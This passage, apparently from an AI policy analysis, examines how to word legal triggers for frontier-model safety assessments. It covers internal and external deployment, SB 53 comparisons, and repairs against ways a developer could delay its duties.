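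| Substantial modification | "A change after which a finding of the last full assessment may no longer hold. Further training, new tools, longer reasoning and weaker safeguards count unless the developer's recorded tests show otherwise." | A regulator can't easily prove what a change did |
| Timing | "The developer must finish a full assessment before extensive internal use or external deployment begins, and before it puts a substantially modified model to either use. It must send the regulator a summary within 14 days after extensive internal use begins and publish one by the first day of external deployment." | Keeps internal plans confidential without hiding them from the government |
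| Decider | "The developer decides first and keeps a dated record. The regulator must answer a written question within 20 working days, and a developer that described the facts fully may rely on the answer. Courts decide disputes." | Allows a launch to go ahead without a lawsuit |
| Updating | "Each year the regulator must review every number in this chapter. It may change a number by rule, after 60 days' notice and within the purpose above." | The numbers will age |
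| Avoidance | "A court must disregard an arrangement if one of its main purposes was to delay or avoid a duty under this chapter." | Backs up the fixed lines |

The computing threshold counts "all later training", including training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, so a developer just under the limit might skip some of that training to stay there. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that the counting rules shouldn't discourage responsible risk reduction. The statute could leave out training whose only purpose is to add safeguards, but developers and regulators would argue about purpose. It would be simpler to keep the full count and rely on the yearly review.

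The purpose and updating rows follow advice from Arnold and Bernardo (2025) in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on that report. They argue that every threshold eventually becomes obsolete, and that legislators resist giving agencies the power to update thresholds for fear of overreach. A purpose clause partly addresses that fear by limiting the changes an agency can make. In this example, it would stop the regulator from using the law against ordinary customer-service chatbots.

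The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend its thresholds itself, whereas SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment, according to the Center for Data Innovation. An American drafter who copies the European approach should expect legal challenges to the regulator's changes. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns of obstacles to rapid updating, including recent changes in American administrative law.

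### Four texts on one release history

The table below applies four triggers to the invented release history. It assumes that the number of staff using the model grows evenly from 40 on day 10 to 1,500 on day 25, that from the start the coding agent can change live software without approval, and that the twelve partners use the model in their ordinary business.

| Text | Day | What sets it off |
| --- | --- | --- |
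| SB 53's "deploy" | 40 | The partners get access |
| General availability | 90 | Any eligible customer can buy access |
| Internal use by 100 staff | 11 | The hundredth employee gets access |
| The drafted clause, in either version | 10 | The agent can change live software without approval |

SB 53's date falls 50 days before general availability because the law requires only that the model be available to one third party, while general availability requires the developer to open sales to every eligible customer.

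SB 53's definition of "deploy" excludes use by staff, which accounts for the 29 days between day 11 and day 40. The table omits the law's separate duties on internal use. If 1,500 staff continue to use the model every day, total staff use will reach about 34,000 person-days before an assessment on day 40, or 109,000 before one on day 90.

The drafted clause takes effect only one day before the 100-staff trigger, but the gap depends on how fast the company expands access. If the other 1,460 people all get access on day 25, the 100-staff trigger moves to that day, while the drafted clause still takes effect on day 10. If engineers approve every change from the start, the drafted clause also doesn't take effect until the hundredth user gets access. If the partners are mainly testing the model, SB 53's date moves to day 60, when the public preview opens, and the two internal triggers don't change.

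Day 10 may be too early for a full assessment. Delaney and colleagues note that METR alone had three weeks with GPT-5 before its public release. Suppose the developer needs until day 21. Under the clause, the 40 engineers can still start on day 10 if someone approves each change the agent makes, and the company can add up to 59 more people. The rest would have to wait until day 21, at most ten days longer than planned. This delay is a real drawback, but the developer can shorten it by starting the assessment before training ends.

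A quicker check before internal use is also practical. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a 24-hour review before staff began using it. A company could require a similar review before the first users get access and the full assessment before extensive use.

### Six hostile readings

Suppose the developer wants to delay the assessment as long as possible. It has engineers approve each change, so internal use counts as extensive only if the model has enough users.

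It begins with its corporate structure. The developer employs 60 of the engineers and a sister company employs the other 1,440. It counts the sister company as part of "the company" when the question is external deployment, but leaves its engineers out when counting "staff". The draft fails because it never defines "the company". The anti-avoidance standard may not help either, since the group may have employed people this way for years. American export officials dealt with a similar problem by looking at where a buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, according to CSET. The repair is a definition:

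> "The company" means the developer and any business that controls it, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. Everyone who works for any of them is staff.

The statute needs the same definition for "the developer". There may still be disputes about who controls a joint venture, but the developer gains little from them, because the venture's engineers count towards the 100 if the developer controls it, and giving them access is external deployment if it doesn't.

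Next, on day 40, the developer gives the partners a 30-day "test" and renews it every month. Each test plan has an end date and lets the partners use all the output in their business. The draft fails again because it requires a plan but doesn't limit what the plan can allow.

> A test may last 60 days in total for each recipient, including renewals and tests of later versions. No more output may be used in ordinary work than the test requires.

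Some useful studies take longer than 60 days, such as research on how a model affects patients over a year. The outside reviewer or regulator could approve an extension before the 60 days end.

The third reading concerns the number of staff. The developer gives access to 99 engineers at a time and replaces them every week, so "100 staff have access" is never true. Each engineer runs 20 agents for 40 hours a week, which comes to 79,200 hours of agent work a week across all 99 engineers. An engineer might approve all 20 agents' changes without reading most of them.

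> Everyone who has had access counts, even if their access has ended. Internal use is also extensive when copies of the model together run for more than 1,000 hours in a week with nobody following them. One person can follow at most three copies at once.

> In any case, a full assessment is due 30 days after anyone except a full-time evaluator first uses the model, whether for work or in a test.

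The second paragraph is a backstop based on dates, which makes the assessment due by day 40 in the invented history. Tests by ordinary staff start the 30 days, so the developer can't run a long test before the count begins. The limit of three copies is a guess, and a company should find out how many its engineers can follow.

Renaming the model doesn't avoid either version of the clause, because the company version applies "under any name" and the statute's test depends on training. A smaller successor is harder for the statute to cover, because a developer can train a small model to imitate a large one (knowledge distillation) with far less than 10^26 operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) discusses this method alongside fine-tuning, expanding an existing model and using more computing power when a model runs. The draft covers "derived"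 models but doesn't define the term. A very broad reading would cover any model trained on web pages, since many pages now contain text written by other models.

> A model is derived from another if it starts from the other's weights or if the developer trains it to imitate the other's outputs.

This covers distillation, fine-tuning and expansion, but not a model that stayed under the threshold in training and becomes dangerous when it reasons for days. Arnold and Bernardo suggest combining compute thresholds with tests of what a model can do, which would help here but make coverage harder to predict. Not every variant needs its own full report. Delaney and colleagues would let a developer report on the riskiest of several similar models and explain why its argument also applies to the others.

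In the fifth reading, the developer opens a consulting business in which an agent does the work. Clients email their requests and receive the results, but none has an account. The developer argues that the clients use a consultant, not the model, much as Diageo's telephone customers did not use SAP's software. The 30-day rule would still bring the assessment forward, but the developer might never have to publish a summary.

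> External deployment includes having the model carry out an outsider's request, unless an employee checks the result before the outsider gets it.

An employee who uses the model to draft a letter and then reads the letter is still using the model internally. The word "checks" is open to abuse, because one person could approve 300 results an hour. A company could log how long each check takes, but a slow check can also be careless.

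In the final case, the developer changes the model slightly every day. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be much more capable, although the company considered each change too small to matter. The draft still covers this case because its baseline is the last full assessment, but in practice perhaps nobody will make the comparison.

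> Every 90 days while a covered model is in use, the developer must repeat the main tests from the model's last full assessment. A bug fix or reworded instruction does not need its own test unless it gives the model new permissions.

Delaney and colleagues also use quarterly reports as a backstop, but they would normally exempt the addition of a single new tool. That is reasonable for a calculator, but a tool that lets the model make payments or change live servers can matter more than months of training. The repaired clause therefore depends on the permissions a tool gives the model.

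No wording can fix false records. A developer that runs the model from accounts it doesn't log can pass the 100-user threshold without leaving evidence where an inspector would look. Kwon and Casper suggest that insiders may be the only reliable source on such violations, which makes whistleblower protection essential. The clause also can't ensure that an assessment is thorough, since a careless one finished on day 9 meets the deadline.

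The anti-avoidance standard is limited because it depends on proof of the developer's purpose, and a well-advised company will record a business reason for everything it does. The clause therefore has to rely mainly on its fixed lines and the 30-day rule.

### A checklist for judging a draft

Arnold and Bernardo list seven considerations for a threshold or definition. The first seven questions below adapt these considerations to deployment triggers, and the last three cover gaps that the hostile readings exposed.

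1. Can the developer tell in advance whether the duty will apply?
2. Can someone measure the event from records that the developer already keeps?
3. Could an outsider check the answer without relying on the developer's word?
4. Does the event come before the harm that the duty is meant to prevent?
5. What is the cheapest way to avoid the trigger, and how much business would the developer lose by doing so?
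6. Would the developer, a critic and a regulator pick the same day in a given release history?
7. Who can change the numbers, how quickly and within what limits?
8. Does every possible user, including affiliates, contractors and agents, fall on one side of the line between internal and external?
9. What happens if nobody decides, or if the tests give no clear answer?
10. Does the duty apply again when the model, its tools or its safeguards change?

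The general-availability trigger does well on the first three questions because the developer chooses the date and announces it. It fails the fourth if the danger comes from internal use. It does badly on the fifth because a developer can sell a "preview" for years and lose almost nothing.
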